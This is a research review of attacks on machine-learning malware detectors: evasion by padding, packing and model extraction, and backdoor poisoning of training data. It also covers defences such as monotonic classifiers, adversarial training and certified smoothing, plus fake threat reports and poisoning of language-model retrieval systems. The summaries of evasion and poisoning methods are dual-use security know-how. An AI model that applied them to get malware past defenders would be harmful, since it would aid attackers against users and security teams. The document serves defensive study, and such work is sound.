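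Cheaper variants can be profitable even if detectors keep catching them just as early. In the illustrative calculation, cutting a variant's cost from $50 to $5 turns a $40 loss into a $5 profit when it is stopped after 10 machines, and 100 such variants would make a $500 profit. Polymorphic engines and crypting services had already made it very cheap to give old programs new disguises, so AI can save the most on changing the program itself, which those tools don't do. Unit 42's count can't show whether this is happening, because it doesn't include the variants' costs or earnings.

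## Experiments in evading learned detectors

A malware author who can easily produce variants still has to get them past detectors. Researchers have measured how hard this is by taking malicious files that a trained detector catches and trying to alter them so that it misses them. The best recent attacks succeed with about four files in five, but nearly every experiment targets a single detector that examines files without running them.

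### Why a program is harder to alter than a photograph

Malware altered to evade a detector is useless to the attacker if it no longer works. This makes programs harder to alter than images. An attacker can fool an image classifier by slightly changing many pixels independently, and the result is still a picture, but one wrong byte in a program's code can stop it from running. Variants written by a language model, an approach that *LLMalMorph* (2025) explores, must also still work to be useful.

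Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that any such attack has to meet:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do its malicious work.
- **Plausibility.** An analyst who inspects the program must find it believable.
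- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive simple clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Preserved semantics is the hardest property to verify, because Cohen showed that no program can always tell whether two variants do the same thing. Researchers therefore either test the altered files or make only changes that should not affect how a program works.

The constraints also make the attacker's calculations less reliable. Suppose a malicious file has the feature vector x, and the attacker works out that adding a change δ would make the detector pass it. The attacker then has to build a real program with those features, and its vector is usually

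```
x + δ + η
```

Here η stands for side effects. For example, adding a call to a system function also requires valid parameters and supporting code, which add features of their own. These can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance. An attack may therefore find feature values that evade the detector but that no working program can have.

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four constraints. It copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and removes nothing. They tested it on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, with full knowledge of two detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. The attack took a few minutes per app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and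 Cavallaro, 2026) reports that it produced an evasive version of every malicious app in all four set-ups that Pierazzi and colleagues tried.

### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker with the full model can calculate which change will lower the score most. One who sees only scores has to find that change by trial and error, and one who sees only verdicts can't tell whether a change helped until the verdict changes.

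Herzog and colleagues used apps from Google Play to compare attackers with different levels of knowledge. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 new labels, and attacked them from July 2022 to December 2024. Each attacker could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to an app. The figures below are averages over all the detectors whose score can fall when code is added, including two that their designers had hardened against such attacks.

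| What the attacker knows | How the attacker picks code to add | Detected malware that then evades |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | At random | 62.3% |
| Verdicts and the features in use | At random, among pieces that add a feature | 82.8% |
| Scores and features | Guided search | 61.3% |
| Scores and features | At random, keeping what lowers the score | 89.5% |
| The full model | The best piece at each step | 96.4% |

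Keeping a detector secret evidently offers limited protection, because an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added code at random still succeeded with most files. However, the limit of 100 added pieces is generous, and the researchers calculated the results from the recorded effects of each piece without running the altered apps. The detectors were also mediocre, with a best F1 of 48%, and the evasion rates exclude malware that a detector already missed.

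### Bytes and packers, 2018 to 2020

Two older experiments explain why detectors that use only static features are so vulnerable to evasion. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) attacked MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, with full knowledge of the model. The attack added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious Windows files. Windows does not execute these bytes, so the files should work as before, although the paper does not report running them.

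The added bytes made up less than 1% of the network's input, yet 60% of the files evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect, so the attack's success depended on using knowledge of the model to choose them. The network was easier to fool than a commercial one would be. Its training set was only part of a collection of about 13,000 files, and it missed 15% of malware even without an attack.

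In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues studied packing, which hides a program's content. They packed tens of thousands of malicious and harmless files with common packers and trained decision trees on static features. The trees could separate packed malware from packed harmless software as long as the packer was in the training data, because most packers leave some traces of the original file.

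The method failed on unfamiliar packers. When the researchers left one packer out of the training data, the false positive rate on files from that packer reached 44%, 47% and 83% in the three cases they highlight. A detector trained on all their packers missed 42% of the packed malware that a security company had collected from its customers. They also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, and the detector could not learn to tell malicious files from harmless ones, however much of the packer's output it was trained on.

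Commercial products had dealt with packing crudely. The researchers packed 613 harmless Windows programs with Themida, a packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Six engines there relied only on machine learning and static features, and 553 of the programs were each flagged by at least five of them. An attacker therefore gains little from using a well-known packer against such engines, but the engines also raise false alarms on harmless packed programs.

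### Learning to evade from verdicts alone

The strongest recent attack on research detectors uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained such a program to choose repeatedly between adding a piece of harmless code to a malicious app and submitting the app to the detector. The program received a large reward for evading the detector and lost a point for each addition and each failed submission, so it learned to use few of either.

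The researchers first practised the attack on a substitute detector they had trained on separate data, then ran it against the real target, which returned only verdicts and allowed 20 queries per app. They combined seven detector designs, three sets of features and two training years into 42 detectors, and tested all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target.

| Attack | Apps that evade | Average queries |
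|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy, substitute of the same design as the target | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Learned strategy, all combinations | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Random choices, all combinations | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| Apps prepared on the substitute and never adjusted | 43.3% | – |

Learning raised the success rate about 19 points above what random choices achieved. The rest of the success came from the supply of harmless code and the fact that the detectors counted it as evidence. The difference between the first and last rows also matters for defenders, because apps prepared in advance often failed against a different detector, whereas a strategy that could react to a few verdicts usually worked. The hardest target was a detector trained by reinforcement learning. The attack succeeded against it 41% of the time when the substitute differed from it in design, features and training year.

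Detectors that were not retrained also became easier to evade as they aged. The attack succeeded on 70% of malware from the detector's own training year, about 79% of malware from the following year and 95% of malware from three years later. The test included only apps that the detectors caught before the attack, so this increase is separate from the detections lost to ordinary drift.

The attack only adds code and is designed to preserve the apps' function, but McFadden and colleagues calculated its effects on the features without running the apps. All seven targets were research models that use static features.

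### Copying commercial products before evading them

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used model extraction to prepare for evading current commercial products. The researchers scanned files with 11 antivirus products, including Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and Avast, and recorded only whether each product flagged a file. For each product, they inferred from changes in the verdicts which bytes its decisions depended on, then trained a network to imitate the product and predict those bytes in new files.

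This took an average of 66.5 queries for each malicious file. The training data contained 100,478 such files, so imitating one product required about 6.7 million scans. At the reported average of 1.9 seconds per malicious file, the process would take a little over two days on a computer that the attacker controls.

The imitations agreed with the real products on 97.4% of test files. When the researchers disguised the bytes they had identified using the imitations, 83.8% of malicious files got past the real products. Evasion rates ranged from 75% for ClamAV to 92% for Dr.Web, with 82% for Defender. The researchers checked whether 48 of the files still worked, and 44 did. If that share holds for the files that evaded detection, about 77% of the malware would both evade detection and work.

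Yang and colleagues also gave two older evasion methods access to the same imitations, but showed them only the verdicts, not the predicted bytes. These methods got 9% and 21% of files past the real products. An imitation that matches a product on ordinary files can still predict poorly how the product will treat altered ones, which limits its use to an attacker.

The experiment is more informative about byte patterns than about learned detectors. For 93% of the malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes, as it would with a traditional signature. The researchers tested only static scans of files no larger than one megabyte, and no product limited the number of queries. An altered file that passes a static scan can still be stopped when it runs.

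After seven months of product updates, agreement between the imitations and the seven products that the researchers could follow had fallen only from 97.5% to 95.9%, though the test files were the same both times. An attacker could therefore use the same imitations for months.

### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

Most of the attacks on research detectors work by padding, which means adding harmless content to the malware. A detector that adds up weighted features is vulnerable to padding because some of its weights are negative. Suppose it flags apps that score at least 1. A malicious app scores 3 because it secretly sends text messages, but several features common in harmless apps each subtract 0.5. If an attacker adds five of these features, the score falls to 0.5 and the detector passes the app, although its malicious code is unchanged.

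A monotonic classifier rules this out. Its score can never fall when a file gains features:

```
score(file + additions) ≥ score(file)
```

The simplest way to do this is to forbid negative weights. The five harmless features then subtract nothing, so the score stays at 3 or rises. This guarantee holds for any addition, even by an attacker who knows the whole model. It should also stop REPLICANT, which only adds code, although McFadden and colleagues did not test their attack on a monotonic detector.

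The drawback is that a monotonic detector can't use evidence that a program is legitimate. A banking app might also score 3 for sending text messages, and an ordinary detector could clear it because of its many harmless features. A monotonic detector has to flag both apps or neither, unless another suspicious feature separates them.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) first measured, on more than a million Windows programs, how much detection is lost when a malware classifier uses only features that attackers can't easily change in the direction that helps them. For example, an attacker can import extra functions but can't easily remove the ones the malware needs. Eight of 13 groups of features qualified. The classifier detected 62% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% compared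 with an ordinary classifier that used all the features.

Herzog and colleagues reduced the cost with a design called MalSets. It turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. An added feature can raise these values but never lower them, so only the final step of the calculation needs a ban on negative weights. MalSets also uses a general language encoder to represent features that did not exist when it was trained, which older designs ignore. None of the five attackers in the earlier table evaded any of the monotonic detectors, but the restriction lowered F1 in every design:

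| Design | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much malware attackers pad. When Herzog and colleagues had an attacker with full knowledge pad every malicious app, the F1 of the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. It fell to 30.3% when the attacker kept padding each app until it looked too harmless to be selected for labeling by an analyst. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4%. If F1 falls in proportion to the share of malware that is padded, the monotonic version is better only when that share exceeds about 85% for the first attack and 54% for the second.

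A company can avoid this choice by running both monotonic and ordinary models. Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models on its servers in late 2018, alongside its ordinary ones. It acknowledges that they detect less malware overall, but reports that each month, on about 200,000 devices, one of them blocks malware that no other model would have stopped. Some of that malware carried valid digital signatures, which an ordinary model may treat as a sign that a file is harmless. Microsoft gives no false positive rate for these models. The guarantee holds for a combined system only if the monotonic model can block a file by itself. If the system averages that model's score with the others, padding can still lower the average.

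Monotonic classifiers offer no protection against an attacker who removes or hides suspicious features. Packing hides them, as did the attack on commercial products, which disguised existing bytes. In experiments with malicious PDFs, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic models resisted insertions better than models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions, but did worse against attackers who could make any change.

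The monotonic approach is nevertheless quite general. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every classifier robust against a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier with suitably processed features. The practical difficulty is finding features that an attacker can change in only one direction.

### Training on evasive files

Adversarial training makes no assumption about the direction of a change. McFadden and colleagues attacked and retrained their detectors in 15 rounds, each time with a new attacker that had full knowledge of the detector. Before this training, such an attacker almost always evaded detection. Afterwards, it succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and an attack that the defender had not trained against succeeded 16.3% of the time.

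The effect of hardening depended heavily on which attack was used in training. When the researchers hardened the detectors with the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always picks the most effective piece of code, the reinforcement-learning attack still succeeded 62% of the time. The older attack tends to reuse a few pieces, so the detectors learned to ignore almost only those.

Hardening lowered the average F1 in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years it raised the average slightly, from 26.7% to 29.5%, perhaps because the artificial variants resembled some later malware. Bošanský and colleagues also found a small benefit on one of their datasets. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports that in earlier work, retraining on evasive files drastically increased false positives.

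The main weakness of adversarial training appeared when attackers could use code that the detector had not been trained against. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against padding with harmless code, using half of their collection. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detectors had become robust to particular pieces of code rather than to padding in general. A monotonic classifier would have resisted both halves equally.

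Ordinary retraining can also undo the protection. When the researchers updated hardened detectors with newly labelled apps, the success rate of attackers with a fixed strategy rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh evasive files at each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost the same F1 as ordinary updating. Attackers who adapted to the updates would probably succeed more often.

### Guarantees for small changes

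Certified defences are supported by mathematical proof rather than by experiments. In randomised smoothing, the detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, a proof shows that no change to the file below a certain size can overturn the verdict.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes a version without randomness, called DRSM, which applies MalConv to separate windows of a file and takes the majority verdict. If MalConv labels 15 of a file's 20 windows malicious, an attacker who alters a stretch of bytes that touches two windows can flip at most two verdicts, which leaves a majority of 13 to 7. To remove the majority, the attacker would have to flip at least five.

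The guarantees are valid only for changes much smaller than the ones attackers make. *RS-Del* (2023) smooths a detector by randomly deleting bytes. Its certified accuracy (the share of files whose verdict is correct and provably stable) was 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024). The same paper notes that several known attacks make larger changes and evade detection. Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended 10,000 bytes in 2018, 78 times that limit. Malware authors can easily add content, so a limit on the size of a change constrains them much less than a limit on the kind of change would.

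### Adding behaviour

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) recommends dynamic features, especially the sequence of system functions that a program calls, because packing and padding leave a program's behaviour intact. The altered bytes that deceive a static detector may leave this sequence unchanged.

Malware can also evade behavioural detectors by staying inactive in a sandbox or by performing harmless actions to dilute the suspicious ones. *Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack on these detectors that alters the actual program.

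Monotonic models counter padding in dynamic detection, as they do in static detection. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applied monotonic networks to logs of running programs. Each new line in the log can raise but never lower the predicted probability that the program is malicious, so harmless actions can't cancel earlier suspicious ones. This also suits real-time detection, because the product can stop a program as soon as that probability crosses the threshold, knowing that later behaviour couldn't reduce it. Long-running legitimate programs may be a problem for the same reason.

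How much a second layer of detection helps depends on which files get past the first. If 84% of altered files pass a static scan and a behavioural detector stops half of those, the attacker's success rate falls to 42%. But the behavioural detector will stop fewer if most of those files stay inactive under observation. Neither Yang and colleagues nor McFadden and colleagues tested their altered files against a behavioural detector, so their results don't show how large the reduction would be.

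### From a laboratory rate to a layered product

A success rate of 79% or 84% is the share of files that got past one layer under the conditions of the experiment, not the chance that an attack on a company will succeed. When a file passes the local scan, a product like Defender may still query the maker's servers about it, test it in a sandbox and monitor it while it runs.

Logging is a good defence against one of the two strongest attacks, extraction through a maker's servers, but a weak one against the other, in which the attacker has practised on a substitute. Suppose again that the maker has a 5% chance of recognising each query as a test. An attacker who needs seven queries for a file, about the average for REPLICANT, goes unnoticed 70% of the time. One who needs 67, about the average for each file that Yang and colleagues probed, goes unnoticed 3% of the time, and extraction requires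 probing 100,000 files this way.

If an attacker extracts the model from a disconnected copy of the product, the vendor has no queries to log. But the imitation, like a private test, lacks whatever the vendor's servers contribute. Limiting the rate of local scans would slow the extraction, although an attacker could use more computers.

Laboratory evasion rates can also understate the threat, because a campaign may need only one file that works. Suppose a layered product stops 80% of altered variants and the outcomes are independent. An attacker who prepares ten variants then has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. To avoid releasing all ten, the attacker has to find out which ones work. For layers that run on the product maker's servers, this requires a test that the maker can see.

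## Experiments in corrupting training data and threat reports

An attacker who alters a file to evade a detector usually has to start again with the next file. Poisoning, or corrupting the data that the detector learns from, takes more work at first but can get many later files past the detector. Malware detectors are especially vulnerable to poisoning because they lose accuracy unless they are retrained on recent files, many of which come from strangers.

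*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) explains why companies accept files that attackers may have supplied. Training a good detector takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is particularly hard to cover, since it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Companies therefore get files and labels from shared platforms such as VirusTotal. Attackers can choose which files they submit to these platforms, though they can't set the labels directly.

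### Fake messages sent alongside a worm

The red herring attack on Polygraph used only genuine copies of a worm, but *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that adds fake ones. An infected computer sends each target a copy of the worm and a harmless message that resembles it. Decoy computers and scan detectors collect everything suspicious from that source, so both messages end up among the samples Polygraph learns from.

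Polygraph sorts its samples into clusters because its designers expected some harmless messages to end up among them by accident. Each message starts in its own cluster. Polygraph then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose shared strings match the smallest amount of harmless traffic. The attacker exploits this by adding a few random strings from each copy of the worm to its fake companion. Hardly any other traffic contains those strings, so Polygraph merges each copy with its companion and builds a signature from the strings they share. The next copy of the worm has different random strings, so it gets through.

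Polygraph's Bayes signatures add up scores for individual strings, so they need a different trick. A string's score is

```
log( share of suspicious messages with it / share of harmless messages with it )
```

Suppose the attacker picks a string that occurs in 10% of harmless messages, cuts it into six overlapping pieces and puts them all in every fake. If half of the suspicious messages are fakes, each piece scores about log(0.5/0.1), or 1.6. A harmless message that contains the original string then scores about 9.7 in total, which may be higher than the worm's score. In one test, a threshold of 9.5 caught every copy of the worm but also flagged 11.7% of harmless requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

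Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version and simulated the attack 45 times with one set of strings and 20 times with another. They counted an attack as successful if the signature missed the worm or, for Bayes signatures, flagged more than 1% of harmless traffic.

| Signature type | Attacks that succeed, one fake per copy | Attacks that succeed, two fakes per copy |
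|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 65–73% | 89–95% |
| Conjunction in a fixed order | 40–60% | 73–90% |
| Bayes | 90–100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 20–44% | 62–85% |

Polygraph's designers had reported that it tolerated 80% harmless messages among its samples. The fakes made up only 50% or 67% of the samples, so deliberate noise does far more damage than accidental noise. Still, with one fake per worm copy, a defender who used all three types of signature would have had at least one useful signature in most trials.

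An attacker may also want the defender to block legitimate traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how to manipulate a signature generator so that its signatures match normal traffic.

*Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), by the same researchers, presented two attacks that work even if the defender tests every new signature on a recording of normal traffic. A recording contains only a sample of past traffic, so a string can be rare in it and still occur in every request for a particular page. In experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

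### Harmless files that teach a detector to pass malware

Attackers can also poison a detector with files that carry correct labels. They add a specific combination of features, called a trigger, to harmless programs and submit these to a shared platform. Antivirus products correctly label the programs harmless, and a detector trained on these programs learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless. The attackers then add the trigger to malware. A weakness planted this way is called a backdoor.

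Severi and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on the original EMBER data, with 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. They chose a trigger of eight features out of 2,351, using a method that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the detector's score. After they added the trigger to 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training data, a detector made of decision trees caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger, all of which it had caught before. Its accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

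That attacker could set any feature to any value, which isn't possible with real programs. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could change independently in a working Windows file. When they built a trigger from these features, the detector still caught about 56% of marked malware. It caught 83% when they used a stealthier trigger, which copied combinations of values already common in harmless files. After marking, all the harmless programs kept their labels, but only 61% to 66% of the malware that the researchers managed to mark still did its malicious work.

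A backdoor that works for any malware leaves a large trace in the model. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors mainly want to protect their own files. They designed their trigger to work only alongside features that one malware family's files already share. They tested it against a neural network detector using about 150,000 Android apps, and altered roughly 100 harmless apps, or 0.1% of the training data. For ten target families, 74% to 98% of the files carrying the trigger evaded the detector. The same trigger usually worked less well for other families, with success rates of 9% to 66%.

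| Attack | Training files altered | Marked malware that evades | Performance on unmarked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, Windows, any feature | 1% | Over 97% | Accuracy changes by less than 0.1 points |
| Severi and colleagues, Android | 2% | 57% | Accuracy falls by at most 0.03 points |
| Yang and colleagues, feature vectors only | 0.1% | 74–98% | F1 of 0.923–0.928, compared with 0.926 |
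| Yang and colleagues, code from real apps | 0.1% | 79–93% | F1 of 0.926, unchanged |

The defender's older samples of the family offered little protection. When Yang and colleagues gave the detector two thirds of the family's unmarked files, correctly labeled, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time. An attacker could also choose to protect only new variants and not those that antivirus companies already know. Limited knowledge of the training data was a bigger obstacle for some families. When the attacker had access to only 10% of the data, the success rate ranged from 49% to 95% across the three families tested.

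In a collection of 100 million files, 0.1% is still 100,000 files and 1% is a million. Neither experiment shows whether an attacker would need the same share of a much larger collection. Yang and colleagues split their data at random to exclude the effects of changing software, so their results don't show how long a backdoor would last as new files arrive.

### Harmless content that sets off a scanner

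Attackers can abuse traditional signatures, which involve no model training. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, inferred the signatures of ClamAV and four commercial scanners by changing bytes in 9,969 known malicious files and noting when a scanner stopped flagging them. On average, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns and 54% were hashes, while the method failed for the remaining 8%.

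The researchers then inserted the byte patterns into harmless Windows programs such as Calculator and Paint. The scanners flagged 68% of the insertions, with rates ranging from 23% for one scanner to 95% for another. The scanner with the lowest rate apparently checked whether the pattern occurred in a plausible place, and the others mostly did not.

Some patterns consist entirely of printable text, which an outsider can get into a file on somebody else's computer without breaking in. Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated three cases:

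- A failed login puts the attacker's chosen username in a log, and the scanner removes the log along with the evidence of password guessing.
- An email puts the pattern in the file that stores the victim's inbox, and the scanner quarantines or deletes the whole inbox.
- A website sets a cookie whose name contains the pattern, and the scanner blocks the browser's cookie file, so the victim has to log in to websites again.

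These attacks work only if the scanner quarantines or deletes files automatically, which was a common default at the time. A vendor can prevent them by restricting each signature to certain file types or exempting important files from quarantine, though malware could then hide in the exempted files. The products have changed since 2016, but in the 2026 experiment that copied 11 antivirus products, most verdicts on malicious files still depended on a few bytes.

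False alarms of this kind could also corrupt training data. A harmless program with an inserted pattern might be labeled malicious on a shared platform, and another company might then train its detector on that label. This is harder if the company requires detections from several products. Only about 5% of the inferred signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so an attacker would usually need a separate pattern for each product.

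### Fake threat reports

Analysts and automated systems also learn from written reports about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested whether professionals could recognise fake reports. They trained GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by current standards, on security news, technical reports and records of software flaws. They then generated fakes by having it continue the opening sentences of real reports. One fake attributed a Chinese espionage group to Russia.

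Ten professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, judged 560 samples in total:

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 206 | 74 |
| Machine-written reports | 220 | 60 |

By these counts, the professionals were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its counts.) They believed 79% of the fakes and rejected 26% of the real reports. They could not look anything up, whereas an analyst at work could check which country a group is usually linked to. The experiment therefore shows that style is a poor guide to whether a report is true, but it is weaker evidence of how many fakes would survive an ordinary check.

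Automated systems may not make such a check. Ranade and colleagues fed their fakes into a database of linked facts about security and got wrong answers from it. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) used language models to write false text that misled the classifiers in systems that extract threat information from social networks, forums and blogs.

In many newer systems, a language model retrieves several documents and bases its answer on them. An attacker can try to get false documents into that selection. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tried to counter this by weighting sources. It links a newer document to an older one if a language model classifies the newer one as continuing the same discussion. A document gets a high score if other high-scoring documents link to it, as in Google's original ranking of web pages. The system retrieves the most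 relevant passages, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest scores.

On a general set of questions with one to five false documents each, the weighting improved accuracy by about 10% to 15%. Jia and colleagues also asked five questions about four hacking groups after planting false reports. The system answered four correctly, with the best genuine source scoring between 0.85 and 0.94 out of 1 and the best false one between 0.25 and 0.33. It gave no answer to the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false documents. Giving no answer is better than repeating false information, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs to respond to an attack.

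Five questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scores. An attacker who knew about them could publish a series of fakes that build on one another.

The method also puts new reports at a disadvantage, because nothing has linked to them yet. Jia and colleagues compensate by adding credit for authors with a good record and lowering the scores of old documents. But with their settings, a document loses only one percentage point of its score per month after an initial period, so a well-connected old report could outrank a new one for years. Building the network of links took a few hours, although later updates could be faster.

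Others check the content of a report instead. In *KGV*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with a graph of facts and improved F1 by 5.7% over earlier methods on a dataset they built for the purpose. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Janku, Xiao and Caris, also proposes using language models to check reports. Such checks are weakest when a threat is completely new, because there are few established facts to compare it with.

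### How an attacker could steer a variant predictor

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a variant predictor, so the risk has to be inferred from how such a predictor works. The Charles River network uses only a family's three latest members and a summary of the family. An attacker who inserts one false member among those three therefore controls a third of the recent history, a far larger share than in the backdoor experiments. The resulting forecast then enters the detector's training data already labelled malicious.

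Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in successive versions, and the predictor extends the trend in a straight line to forecast 4. If the attacker releases a decoy with the value 7, the best-fitting line through the latest three values (2, 3 and 7) gives a forecast of 9. A detector that judges files by their nearest neighbours might then flag harmless programs with values around 9. It would probably still catch a real variant at 4, which is close to the known version at 3.

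In this example the attacker causes false alarms but does not evade the detector. To evade it, the attacker would need a variant so different from its predecessors that the detector could catch it only with a correct forecast. The Charles River forecasts added just 11 detections, so an attacker who ruined every forecast would get few extra variants past the detector. Poisoning would be more worthwhile against a company that relied more heavily on forecasts.

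The attacker would first have to make the decoy similar enough for the system to group it with the family. This step is plausible, since Severi and colleagues cite a 2014 attack on Malheur, a tool that groups malware by behaviour. The decoy's place in the family's history should be easier to control, because malware authors can forge compilation dates and choose when to upload a file.

Bošanský and colleagues trained their network on many files from each period, so a single decoy should have less effect. But they also applied the changes learned from one malware family to others, which could spread a false trend.

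A wrong forecast is also harder to correct than a wrong label. Analysts can check a label by scanning the file again or taking it apart, but they have no file to check a forecast against. If no file resembling the forecast ever appears, nobody finds out that it was wrong. A company could discard forecasts that closely resemble known harmless files, but it would also lose correct forecasts of malware that imitates legitimate software.

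### What cleaning the data costs

Severi and colleagues tested three filters that search the training data for suspicious groups or outliers. They gave the defender an advantage by assuming the attacker would use the most influential features, so the filters examined only 32 of them. The table shows the results for decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files among about 300,000 harmless ones and triggers limited to the 17 changeable features.

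| Filter | Strong trigger: poisoned files removed | Strong trigger: harmless files lost | Stealthy trigger: poisoned files removed | Stealthy trigger: harmless files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by density | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation forest, which flags files that are easy to separate from the rest, removed every file with the strong trigger and raised detection of marked malware from 56% to 99%. It also removed about 4% of the harmless files. These were probably unusual programs, which are the most important to include in training to avoid false alarms. When isolation forest used all the features instead of 32, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

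Isolation forest also missed nearly all the files with the stealthy trigger, but that trigger let only 17% of marked malware through. The attacker therefore had to choose between a strong backdoor and a hidden one, at least with this method. Jigsaw Puzzle weakens that trade-off. Yang and colleagues tested it against a backdoor detector trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models. The detector rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one 96% of the time for an ordinary backdoor, but only 52% to 55% of the time for Jigsaw Puzzle, where guessing would give 50%. A defender could search for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but the attacker could split the family into smaller groups with different triggers.

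The monotonic detectors used against padding should also resist some backdoors, although neither backdoor study tested one. Jigsaw Puzzle's trigger only adds features, which can't lower a monotonic detector's score, whatever the training data contained. Poisoned files could still reduce the weight such a detector gives to suspicious features. A monotonic design also reduces accuracy and would not stop triggers that change existing values, as some triggers for Windows files do.

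Clean reference sets are useful mainly against crude attacks. The allergy attacks succeeded despite a check against recorded normal traffic. Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out the strings used in their fakes, but found about 300 candidate strings in only 5,000 requests. An attacker could switch among them, and filtering out every possible string would be slow and might remove some that a genuine worm signature needs. A company could also train only on files from sources it trusts, but it would lose much of the variety that led it to use shared platforms.

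Waiting before trusting a file, as EMBER2024 did, helps when the file's first label is wrong. But it does nothing against Severi and colleagues' attack, because the poisoned files really are harmless and will still be harmless a month later.

Waiting also makes the detector slower to learn about new malware. On the families that changed most in Avast's data, a detector scored seven points lower when its training data lacked only the test week's malware. If a company held back every new file for a month, its detector would also lack the malware from the previous four weeks.

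## Reported attacks on deployed detectors and AI analysis tools

Researchers trained most of the detectors in these experiments themselves. A smaller number of public reports describe attacks on products that customers were using at the time. One well-documented case proves that an attack can work on a real product, but even dozens of cases can't establish a success rate, because researchers tend to publish the attempts that work and a victim whose detector missed a malicious file may never find out.

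### The Cylance bypass

On 18 July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a way to get most malware past the neural network in CylancePROTECT, the product whose 2015 model SE Labs had tested on later malware. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight executives Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who found that the model relied heavily on text inside files and was strongly biased towards one computer game. When they added text from the game to a malicious file, the file's score changed enough for it to pass, although its code stayed the same.

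This attack used padding against a commercial product. Skylight reported that it worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center is an American organisation that coordinates responses to software flaws. Its advisory, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The advisory concludes that an unskilled attacker could use the method with little effort at either rate.

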